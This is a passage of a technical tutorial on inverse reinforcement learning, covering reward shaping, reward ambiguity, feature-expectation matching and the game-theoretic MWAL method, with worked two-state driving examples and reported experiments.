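The reward in the last column gives each of the following plans the same value as the true reward does. The driver may seem to want to crash, since swerving earns 5.5 at once and steady driving earns 1, but steady driving is worth 10 in the long run. Swerving, climbing straight back and then driving steadily is worth 5.5 − 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. Swerving and staying in the Ditch is worth 5.5 − 9 × 0.5 = 1.

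The bonus for entering the Ditch cancels because the driver pays it back later, either all at once by climbing or in instalments by staying. In general, the discounted sum of the added terms along a path is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions, so every policy's value from that state shifts by the same amount. The uniform constant is the special case in which all states have the same potential. The argument needs an agent that looks ahead with the same discount factor γ, because the added terms would make a driver who cared only about the next reward swerve.

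Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward can change the optimal policy in some environment. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of course notes, adds that this proof requires what Ng and colleagues call complete transition dynamics, and that Porteus had found the forward result in 1975.

The converse doesn't limit the ambiguity in a single known environment, where many more changes to the reward leave the expert's behaviour the same. For example, suppose only the reward for swerving changes, from 1 to 1.8. No potential produces this change, but swerving is now worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.9, so the expert still drives steadily. If half of all swerves then fail and leave the car on the Road, swerving is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 10.35, and the best driver swerves. Under the true reward it would be worth 9.55, and the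 best driver wouldn't swerve. Both rewards fit the original demonstrations, even though they lead to opposite behaviour in the changed environment. Armstrong and Mindermann call this "experimental" ambiguity, and observing the expert in other environments can reduce it.

### Places the expert never goes

Recordings are less informative than a full policy. In the two-state world, they show only that steady driving beats every plan that involves swerving.

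If the reward depends only on the state, this is still enough to justify climbing, since the Road must be at least as good as the Ditch. It is not enough if the reward can also depend on the action. Suppose that climbing has a reward of −5, because the driver hates the effort, and that each step of staying in the Ditch has a reward of 0.5. From the Ditch, staying forever is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5, while climbing out is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, so this driver would stay. On the Road, swerving is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, against 10 for driving steadily, so the driver would still avoid the Ditch and its recordings would be identical to the expert's.

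Steady driving only sets an upper limit on the value of the Ditch. Any rewards there that keep its value within this limit are consistent with the driving, so the learner's behaviour in the Ditch depends on the rule it uses to choose among them. The same gap causes trouble for behavioural cloning. IRL fills it only if the learner assumes something about the reward, such as that it depends only on the state.

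Kim and colleagues work with the whole set of compatible rewards, which they also describe with linear inequalities. They prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set. The set strictly shrinks when a new demonstrator behaves close enough to optimally and spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody had visited. A demonstration of a driver sliding into the Ditch and climbing out would therefore help to identify the reward, just as it would help a clone.

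### Goals or mistakes?

So far the expert has been optimal. Suppose it now swerves into the ditch once by accident and climbs out. A learner that assumes perfect optimality must treat steady driving and swerving as equally good, which requires r_Road = r_Ditch. Only constant rewards satisfy this, so a single mistake rules out every useful reward.

Practical methods therefore allow for mistakes. Many, including the maximum-entropy model, assume that the expert is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human errors aren't just noise. People forget things, plan only a few steps ahead, hold false beliefs and show systematic biases, and a method that treats these as noise will wrongly infer preferences from repeated mistakes.

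Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns: a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The learner sees only the policy p(R), but it already knows that policy in every state, so no further observation could help. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is that one such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

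Steady driving, for example, fits a competent driver with the reward (1, 0). It fits just as well with a driver whose reward is (−1, 0), who wants to leave the Road but always picks the worst available plan. A learner that adopted the second reward and planned competently would head for the Ditch and stay there, so its true value would be 1 instead of 10.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that no cautious policy can avoid this problem. Whatever the learner does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward it can't rule out. In the two-state world, with rewards between −1 and 1 for each state-action pair, the largest possible loss is 20, so the learner always risks a loss of at least 10.

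A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and competence seems simpler than a perfect talent for failure. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also yield the policy, by one extra instruction that applies the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy, because a few instructions are enough to build them from it:

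- a reward of zero, with a planner that always outputs the policy;
- a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that grabs the smallest.

Likewise, negating both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation gives the same behaviour at the cost of a few more symbols.

These results are proven, given a programming language that can express the operations briefly. The other half of the argument is that the explanation people would find reasonable is substantially more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge is a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that a reasonable explanation needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements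 of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from biases.

Critics reply that these points show only that the reasonable explanation is complicated, and that human behaviour is complicated too. If people do pursue goals through imperfect planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might include those goals and that planning, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. The critics also argue that the same reasoning would discredit the use of simplicity in physics, where a "law" that lists every event also fits all the observations.

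Armstrong's side answers both points. A reasonable explanation implies both the behaviour and how far each action falls short of the best one. For the absurd pairs, this shortfall is zero everywhere or the same at every step. Unless there is a simple way to compute human biases from human behaviour, the reasonable explanation has to be longer. As for physics, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later post about the paper, points out that people in this setting attribute preferences to someone so that they can satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better. We therefore can't choose between the explanations by how well they predict behaviour.

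The conjecture remains unproven, and the point about negated rewards is weaker than it looks. Under the usual way of turning complexity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. Explanations of "comparable" complexity can therefore have very different probabilities, although which is more probable may depend on the programming language. None of this affects the first theorem, which shows that behaviour places no restriction on the reward without some assumption about how the expert plans.

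Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People regularly agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A learner could be given such assumptions too.

Kim and colleagues assume only a declared limit on how much value each demonstrator loses. Suppose that a driver swerves one time in twenty and always climbs out of the Ditch, and that state rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the learner assumes that this driver loses at most 0.5 in discounted value, the Ditch's reward can exceed the Road's by no more than about 0.06. If it assumes a loss of at most 9, it can't rule out any reward, and the driver may have been trying to reach the Ditch.

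## Is it enough to match feature expectations?

Abbeel and Ng accept that the demonstrations leave the reward undetermined, and they look for a policy that does about as well as the expert whichever reward is the true one. When the reward is linear in the features, a policy's value is w·μ(π). With μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, the learner's value and the expert's differ by

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖,

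where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the product of two vectors is largest when they point the same way, and it then equals the product of their lengths. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps the length of w at 1 or below. A learner whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's therefore has a value within ε of the expert's.

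This holds for every permitted w at once, so the learner doesn't need to recover the true one. In the two-state world, the alternating car's feature expectations, (5.26, 4.74), are 6.70 away from the steady expert's (10, 0). The alternating car loses only 4.74 under the true weights (1, 0), but it loses 6.70 under (0.71, −0.71), the most it can lose under any weights of length 1. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) show in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that the distance between feature expectations always equals the largest gap that any weights of length at most 1 can produce.

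### Finding a policy that matches

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Pick any policy and estimate its feature expectations by running it.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

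The margin in step 2 is

t = max over w of min over j of w·(μ_E − μⱼ),

where μⱼ is the vector of the j-th policy on the list. Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories has a similar step, but the limit on the length of w turns the linear programme into a quadratic one. A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. This version of the algorithm is therefore the max-margin method.

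An imperfect expert shows why the list matters. Suppose the expert swerves one time in twenty and then stays in the Ditch, so μ_E = (6.90, 3.10). The learner starts with a policy that swerves at once and stays there, with μ = (1, 9). The weights (0.71, −0.71) separate the expert from this policy by 8.34, and the best policy for these weights drives steadily, with μ = (10, 0). The expert's vector lies on the line between the vectors of these two policies, so no weights favour the expert over both. The largest margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops.

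A mixture of the two policies on the list matches the expert, although neither does alone. Before each trip the learner picks one policy at random, steady driving with probability 65.5% or swerving and staying with probability 34.5%, and follows it for the whole trip. The mixture's feature expectations are (6.90, 3.10). In general, a small margin means that the expert's vector is close to some mixture of the policies on the list, and a second quadratic programme finds that mixture. The textbook version by Gammelli and colleagues instead returns the best-matching single policy. In this example that is steady driving, which is 4.39 away from the expert, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

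The mixture matches the expert perfectly, but the final weights are useless as an estimate of the reward. A margin of zero comes from weights that are either zero or equal on the Road and the Ditch, and in both cases the reward is constant.

Syed and colleagues' division rule turns the mixture into an ordinary policy that randomises at each step. The mixture makes 6.90 discounted visits to the Road and swerves on 0.345 of them, so the ordinary policy swerves 5% of the time, exactly as the expert does. This agreement is partly luck, because a driver who swerves half the time but always climbs straight out also has feature expectations of (6.90, 3.10), and the learner would have built the same mixture from that driver's demonstrations. Many policies can match feature expectations equally well, and the algorithm includes no rule for choosing among them.

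Abbeel and Ng's projection method doesn't need the quadratic programme in step 2. It keeps only one point, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses the vector from that point to μ_E as the weights. After finding the best policy for these weights, it moves the point along the line towards the new policy's feature expectations and stops where the line passes closest to μ_E.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised this as a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the set is a many-sided solid whose corners are the feature expectations of deterministic policies. With |S| states and |A| actions there can be |A|^|S| such policies, too many to list, but reinforcement learning finds the corner furthest in any given direction.

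### Rounds, demonstrations and computation

With k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after a number of rounds of order at most

k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ).

Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithm by applying known results about Frank–Wolfe. Halving the distance to the expert can still take four times as many rounds. They also add "away steps", which take weight off policies that entered the mixture early and no longer help. The bound on the error then shrinks by a constant factor per round. That factor depends on the shape of the solid. They leave open how the factor relates to the task, so it could be very close to 1. In tests on a small gridworld and a driving simulator, away steps clearly sped up convergence.

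These bounds all limit the number of rounds, but each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Ambainis and Lim (2025) work out how accurately the learner has to solve it in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*. In their bound, ε² becomes ε² minus the solver's error, so matching the expert to within 0.1 requires a solver that comes within 0.01 of the optimum. Their quantum algorithm speeds up each round when there are many features and actions, but its running time grows much faster than the classical algorithm's as the required accuracy rises.

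Ho and colleagues avoid solving these problems in full. In each round, they find the weights under which the current policy does worst relative to the expert, then improve the policy slightly under those weights. They trained neural networks this way on control problems with more than 600 input variables. This method has a weaker guarantee, because it may stop at a policy that doesn't match the expert but that no small change improves.

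The learner also has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng allow half of the tolerance ε for this. Each of the k averages must then be accurate to within ε/(2√k), and it is, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

With 64 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. It doesn't include the number of states, whereas Rajaraman and colleagues' worst-case loss for cloning grows with that number.

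### A gridworld and five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in 2004 on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. About one block in ten carried a reward, and the 64 features recorded which block the agent was in. The projection method converged slightly faster than the max-margin method.

One rival method copied the expert's action in every recorded square and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule for each block. Feature matching approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the 100,000 in the calculation above. Direct copying needed many more demonstrations than feature matching. The block rules did better than copying when there were few demonstrations, but they never reached the expert's level because the right move differs between squares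 in the same block.

The set-up favoured feature matching. The reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features that the learner received, and the learner could compute optimal policies from known transition probabilities, which the mimic didn't use. Abbeel and Ng also used the true reward to pick the best policy on the method's list, and scored the method by that policy. A learner without the reward couldn't have made that choice. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the advantage came from matching itself.

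In the other experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers looked through the policies and picked one. The collision figures below are shares of driving time:

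| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty: drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
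| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The learner reproduced each style recognisably, though not exactly. For example, the nasty expert spent 47% of its time in the middle lane, while its imitator spent 32%. Abbeel and Ng couldn't report a score, since nobody had defined a true reward for any of the styles.

The weights are more sensible than the theory guarantees. The last two drivers collided equally often, but the weight on collisions is more than ten times larger for the one who was aiming at other cars. For the driver who ignored them, nearly all the weight is on the lanes.

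### Bad experts

The nasty driver's imitator collides slightly more often than the nasty driver. The reward determines whether that makes it better or worse, and the guarantee limits the difference either way. A learner that matches a bad expert is equally bad. In the two-state world, a learner that matches the expert who swerves one time in twenty has a value of 6.90, although it could collect 10 by driving steadily.

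The learner can't safely improve on this expert without knowing something about the reward weights w. Spending more time on the Road raises the reward if the weights are (1, 0) but lowers it if they are (0, 1). Methods that treat imitation as a game can outperform the expert by assuming in advance which features are good.

A person can also supply the missing judgement by choosing a policy from the list. When the algorithm stops, the list contains, for any permitted weights, a policy that does at least as well as the expert to within ε. In the example, the list includes steady driving, which anyone who prefers the Road to the Ditch would pick over the mixture. Abbeel and Ng show that the person never has to examine more than k + 1 policies. Mixing matches the expert's feature expectations without human judgement, but gives up the chance to pick a better policy.

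### When a feature is missing

The guarantee also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features. Suppose an expert avoids a tree by passing one metre to its left on half of its drives and one metre to its right on the other half. If the only feature is the car's sideways position relative to the tree, the expert's average is zero. A car that drives straight into the tree also averages zero, so it matches the expert perfectly. Osa and colleagues note that the average trajectory is a special case of a feature expectation, so a learner that matches the expert's average trajectory can make the same mistake.

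The crashing car has the same value as the expert under every reward proportional to sideways position. But a penalty for hitting the tree is not proportional to position, because it is large in the middle and zero on both sides. If we add a feature that is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, the expert's feature expectations become (0, 0) and the crashing car's become (0, 1), so they no longer match. A learner that passes on either side equally often still matches the expert.

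Adding features that describe the path in more detail doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the extra feature is the square of the sideways position, which averages 1 for the expert and 0 for the car that always crashes. A learner can match both features by hitting the tree on half its drives and passing 1.41 metres away on the others, alternating sides. The features have to capture what the reward depends on, and a designer who leaves out collisions can't make up for it with more statistics about position.

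Features that capture most of the reward still give a weaker guarantee. Suppose that the true reward is w·φ(s) plus a remainder that never exceeds e in size. The remainder can add up to e per step to the expert's reward and take up to e per step from the learner's, so

gap ≤ ε + 2e/(1−γ).

Abbeel and Ng describe this as graceful degradation, since the loss is proportional to the remainder, the part of the true reward that the features don't capture. At γ = 0.99, though, a remainder of 0.05 can reduce the return by 10 out of a possible 100. If the features omit collisions and the true reward penalises them heavily, the remainder is large and the bound guarantees little.

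*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) defines a "teaching risk", which measures how far a policy that looks optimal through the learner's features can fall short under the true reward. When this risk is small, a learner that matches a good teacher's feature expectations is guaranteed to perform nearly optimally. The learner can't calculate the risk alone, because doing so requires the true reward. The paper proposes that a teacher first explain the features that reduce the risk most and then demonstrate the task. In experiments, this worked consistently better than teaching randomly chosen features.

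Including every conceivable feature would avoid the problem but require far more data. With one feature for each of the 16,384 squares in Abbeel and Ng's grid, the bound on the number of demonstrations is more than 400 times higher than with 64 features.

### Learning the features

More recent methods learn the features from experience, usually together with successor features. The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the expected discounted feature totals after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. They are an action value split up by feature, so Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a). For the steady driver who would climb out of the Ditch, ψ(Road, swerve) is (9.1, 0.9), and the weights (1, 0) give the familiar action value of 9.1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Dayan in 1993. Its practical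 advantage comes from the relation

ψ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ E[ ψ(s′, a′) ],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A neural network can use this relation to learn long-run totals from single steps, without waiting for whole trajectories to finish.

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses successor features to match an expert's feature expectations. As in the projection method, the reward weights are the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. But the learner's feature expectations come from its current policy instead of a mixture of policies, and each update improves the policy by a small step instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, the method doesn't need the expert's actions, so it can learn from motion capture.

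Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated movement tasks with one demonstration each. Its average score, scaled to make the tasks comparable, was 16% higher than its competitors', which included behavioural cloning. They also compared six ways of obtaining features, and training a network to predict the next state from the current features and the action worked best. Features from a random, untrained network did well on a four-legged robot but poorly on the two other types of body, so the choice of features still matters when nobody designs them by hand.

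Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no way to ensure the learned features span the true reward. They expect the features to be rich enough if they distinguish many kinds of behaviour, and their results support this for walking and running, where predicting the next state already requires a good description of movement. The same training might not produce a feature for something that matters to people but hardly affects what happens next, such as a scratch on a car's paint.

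The restriction also applies to work from 2026. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes policies trained in advance for many possible weights, so they can be used on new tasks without further training. Their optimality is guaranteed only for rewards in the linear span of the features. *BeJEPA* (2026) uses successor features to make a simulated humanoid reach target poses and follow recorded movements. Its reward measures how similar the current state is to the target in a learned representation, so two poses that the network represents identically get the same reward, even if the humanoid is falling in one of them.

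## What does treating imitation as a game change?

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations performs about as well as the expert, so if the expert performs badly, the learner does too. Syed and Schapire pointed this out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They instead required the learner to do at least as well as the expert under every reward considered possible, and allowed it to do better.

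They set this up as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a mixture of policies, and the critic picks a reward by choosing weights w for the features. The learner receives

w·(μ(π) − μ_E),

which is its value minus the expert's under the critic's reward, and the critic receives the negative of that. In reality, no opponent sets the reward. The critic represents the learner's ignorance: if the learner does well under the worst permitted reward, it does at least as well under the true one, provided that the true one is permitted.

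The critic's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, whereas Abbeel and Ng's weights could have either sign. With non-negative weights, more of a feature can never lower the reward. The designer therefore has to define every feature beforehand so that more of it is better, for example by counting steps without a collision instead of collisions.

### Why the learner never has to lose

The value of the game is the most that the learner can secure whatever the critic does:

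v* = max over mixtures of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

In this formula the learner commits itself first and the critic responds, which looks like a disadvantage. But von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the order makes no difference when both players can mix their choices:

max over mixtures of min over w = min over w of max over mixtures.

On the right-hand side, the critic chooses the reward first. The learner can then choose the best policy for that reward, which is at least as good as the expert's, so the learner's payoff is never negative and v* ≥ 0.

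Syed and Schapire used this argument because their learner mixes deterministic policies while the expert may randomise, so it isn't obvious that the learner can match the expert's feature expectations. It can, because every policy's feature expectations are a weighted average of those of deterministic policies. Matching the expert always gives a payoff of zero, so any solution to the game must do at least as well.

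### A game small enough to solve

Suppose there are two features, each scaled so that its total lies between 0 and 1, and the learner can mix three policies. The expert's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5).

| Policy | Feature expectations | Lead over the expert |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| C | (0.8, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.2) |

The critic does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest, so the learner has to make its smallest lead as large as possible. C alone secures 0.2. Mixing in some of B raises the lead on the second feature and lowers it on the first, and the best mixture makes the two equal. If p is the share of C,

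0.8p − 0.5 = 0.7p + (1 − p) − 0.5,

which gives p = 10/11. Both features then come to 8/11, and the learner beats the expert by 8/11 − 1/2 = 5/22, or about 0.227, under every permitted reward.

The critic can also prevent the learner from getting more than this. With weights (x, 1 − x), C is worth 0.7 + 0.1x and B is worth 1 − x. These are equal at x = 3/11, where both are worth 8/11 and A is worth only 3/11. The expert is worth 0.5 under any permitted weights, so with weights (3/11, 8/11) no mixture beats the expert by more than 5/22.

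Feature matching would return half A and half B, the only mixture that gives (0.5, 0.5). The game's solution doesn't use A at all.

### Where the improvement comes from

Now suppose the designer was wrong about the first feature, and its true weight is −1 while the second feature doesn't matter. The best mixture is then worth −0.727 and the expert −0.5. The learner loses 0.227, as much as it was expected to gain, while a mixture of half A and half B would have lost nothing.

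A cautious designer can add a negated copy of each feature. If the learner is ahead of the expert on a feature, it is behind by the same amount on the negated copy, and vice versa. Any difference from the expert therefore leaves the learner behind on some feature, and the critic puts all the weight there. The learner can guarantee zero only by matching the expert on every feature. In the example, the value of the game drops to 0, and the solution is again half A and half B.

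Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, proves this separately for each feature, so a designer can negate only the doubtful ones. If only the first feature is in doubt, the learner must keep it at 0.5 but can still raise the second. A mixture of 5/8 C and 3/8 B has feature expectations of (0.5, 0.8125), so it does no worse than the expert whether the first feature is good or bad.

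The learner can therefore beat the expert because the designer has ruled out some rewards, not because of the game itself. In the two-state world, the expert that swerves one time in twenty and then stays in the Ditch has feature expectations of (6.90, 3.10). If the designer lists "on the Road" and "in the Ditch" as two good features, the learner can't improve on this expert, because the two totals always add up to 10 and any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. If the designer lists only "on the Road", the learner drives steadily and collects 10. With a single feature, the game is ordinary reinforcement learning and the demonstrations no longer matter.

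*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) also relies on knowing whether more of each feature is better or worse. It measures how far a trajectory falls short of beating a demonstrated one by a set margin on every cost feature, and trains the learner to reduce that shortfall. A learner with no shortfall is acceptable under any of the cost functions that define what the demonstrator would accept.

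### Solving large games

Written out as a table, the game has one row for each feature and one column for each deterministic policy, which usually means far too many columns to list. Syed and Schapire adapted an algorithm by Freund and Schapire that never needs the full table. They called the result MWAL, for "multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning":

1. Give each of the k features a weight of 1.
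2. Divide the weights by their sum to get w.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and calculate its feature expectations μ.
4. For each feature i, calculate g(i) = ((1−γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4, and multiply the feature's weight by β^g(i).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then return the mixture that gives each round's policy a probability of 1/T.

The number β is 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is slightly below 1. The value g is the learner's lead on a feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feature on which the learner is far ahead has a high g, so it loses weight relative to a feature on which the learner is behind.

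In the worked game, assuming the features are already multiplied by 1−γ, C is the best policy for equal weights. Each round of C raises the second feature's weight relative to the first by a factor of β^(−0.025). Once the first feature's share of the weight falls below 3/11, B becomes the best policy, and one round of B changes the ratio by β^0.25, which undoes ten rounds of C. From then on the algorithm plays about ten rounds of C for each round of B, as in the exact solution. If T is 10,000, C is the best policy for roughly the first 3,350 rounds, and the final mixture secures a lead of 0.218 instead of the exact solution's 0.227.

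Zahavy and colleagues give a short proof that the method works in general. It uses the critic's regret, which is how much worse the critic does on average than it would have done with the best fixed weights in hindsight. In each round the learner plays the best policy against the current weights, so its payoff is at least v*. The average payoff over all rounds is then at least v* too. If the critic's regret is small, the best fixed weights could not have made that average much lower. Writing μ_mix for the mixture's feature expectations,

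v* ≤ (1/T) Σₜ wₜ·(μₜ − μ_E) ≤ min over w of w·(μ_mix − μ_E) + regret.

The mixture's worst-case lead therefore falls short of v* by at most the regret. With multiplicative weights, the regret is at most on the order of √(ln k / T) / (1−γ).

According to *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), the projection algorithm's critic responds fully to the learner's current mixture, whereas MWAL's critic adjusts its weights gradually.

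### Rounds, time and data

Syed and Schapire needed a number of rounds of order ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis. If every calculation is exact, their bound is

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²), with ε′ = ε/3.

With 64 features and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value, this comes to about 17,000 rounds. With 16,384 features, one for each square of Abbeel and Ng's grid, it comes to only about 39,000. The projection algorithm's bound grows 256-fold between the two cases, even after Zahavy and colleagues removed its logarithm.

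MWAL does less well than the projection algorithm with away steps when the learner needs high accuracy. Zahavy and colleagues note that methods like MWAL can't guarantee an error of ε in fewer than on the order of 1/ε² rounds, a limit that the projection algorithm with away steps avoids.

Counting rounds also leaves out how long each one takes. In every round, MWAL solves a complete reinforcement learning problem, as the projection algorithm does, and calculates k feature expectations. Syed timed it on a grid of 24 by 24 squares, stopping when the learner reached 95% of the expert's value. It took 14 seconds with 64 features and 130 seconds with 576. With nine times as many features, ln k grew by only half, but MWAL took about nine times as long, probably because it had to calculate more feature expectations.

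The number of demonstrations in Syed and Schapire's guarantee is

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

For 64 features, the same tolerance and 95% confidence, this requires about 14,000 demonstrations, compared with about 100,000 under Abbeel and Ng's formula. The factor of k disappears because the estimate only has to be accurate on each feature separately. Syed and Schapire thought the same improvement applied to the projection algorithm, so they didn't count it as an advantage of the game.

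Both methods assume that the learner knows how its actions change the state. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for a learner that doesn't. This learner estimates the transitions for state-action pairs that the expert visits often and treats every other pair as leading to a "dead state", so it can outdo the expert only by recombining actions that the expert took often.

### Driving better than the demonstrator

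Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway, using three features. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise. The off-road feature was 0 off the road and 1/2 on it. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three available speeds. The fast expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

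| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road incidents per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

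The bad expert is worse than a careful driver on all three features, so the learner can safely ignore it. But if the true reward depended only on speed, a learner that drove more slowly than the fast expert would do worse than that expert, so MWAL keeps driving at top speed and still has a collision every two seconds. Any sensible person would slow down, but the limits on the permitted rewards don't require collisions to matter more than speed.

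When there is no expert, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, so the learner maximises its own value under the worst permitted reward. In their driving experiment, this learner drove as fast as it could without risking a collision.

Syed later tested three experts that were each the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. When the reward depended only on an expert's best feature, MWAL did as well as that expert. Averaged over 10,000 randomly chosen rewards, it scored higher than all three: 9.83 to 8.25 against the fast expert, 8.76 to 6.32 against the one that avoided collisions, and 9.74 to 7.49 against the one that stayed on the road.

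These are toy simulations, and in all of them the assumed direction of each feature's effect on the reward was correct. They show how much a learner can gain from correct assumptions about the reward. Neither set of driving tests measured how much it loses when an assumption is wrong.

### Results the guarantee doesn't explain

The value of the game is zero against the fast expert, because no policy can beat it on speed. The guarantee then ensures only that the learner is no worse than the expert, so a learner that copied every collision would satisfy it. MWAL nevertheless had fewer than half as many collisions as the expert.

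Syed's explanation is that MWAL tends to find a "lexicographically" optimal solution, which makes the smallest lead as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. He proves that the algorithm reaches such a solution in games that meet certain technical conditions. In the driving example, this happens because MWAL only multiplies the positive weight on collisions by positive numbers, so the weight never becomes zero. Among policies that drive at top speed, reinforcement learning therefore favours one with fewer collisions.

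The solution also depends on the units of the features, because the learner compares its leads across them. In the worked game, halving every value of the second feature raises B's share of the best mixture from 9% to 21%. A learner that matches feature expectations exactly isn't affected, because changing a feature's units scales its total and the expert's by the same factor.

The careful driver in the last row of the table is careful partly because of such a choice. It scores 1/2 on both the collision and off-road features, which is the maximum, so any collision would lower its worst score. If the designer had set this maximum to 1 for both features, the careful driver's worst score would have been 3/4, for speed. A driver that went at top speed, stayed on the road and spent a fifth of its time in contact with other cars would have had a worst score of 0.8, so the algorithm would have preferred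 it. Syed shows that lexicographically optimal solutions are unaffected by some changes of units that would affect other solutions, but not by all changes.

### What happens to the zero reward

The game rules out the zero reward without the additional preference that Ng and Russell needed, because the critic gains nothing by choosing that reward.

In the two-state world, the steady expert has feature expectations of (10, 0), and a learner that swerves and stays in the Ditch has (1, 9). Both are worth 0 under a zero reward and 5 under the constant reward (1/2, 1/2), so the critic's payoff is 0 in either case. Under (1, 0) the learner is 9 behind, so the critic chooses that reward. Whenever the learner does worse than the expert under some permitted reward, the critic gets a higher payoff from that reward than from one under which they are equal, so a poor learner can't benefit from rewards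 that don't distinguish good driving from bad.

The learner is protected under every reward in the class, and only under those. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this protection as a bound. Let Δ be the largest error, over all the permitted rewards, in the expert's value as estimated from the demonstrations. If the learner minimises its worst shortfall against those estimates, its true gap satisfies

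gap ≤ 2Δ.

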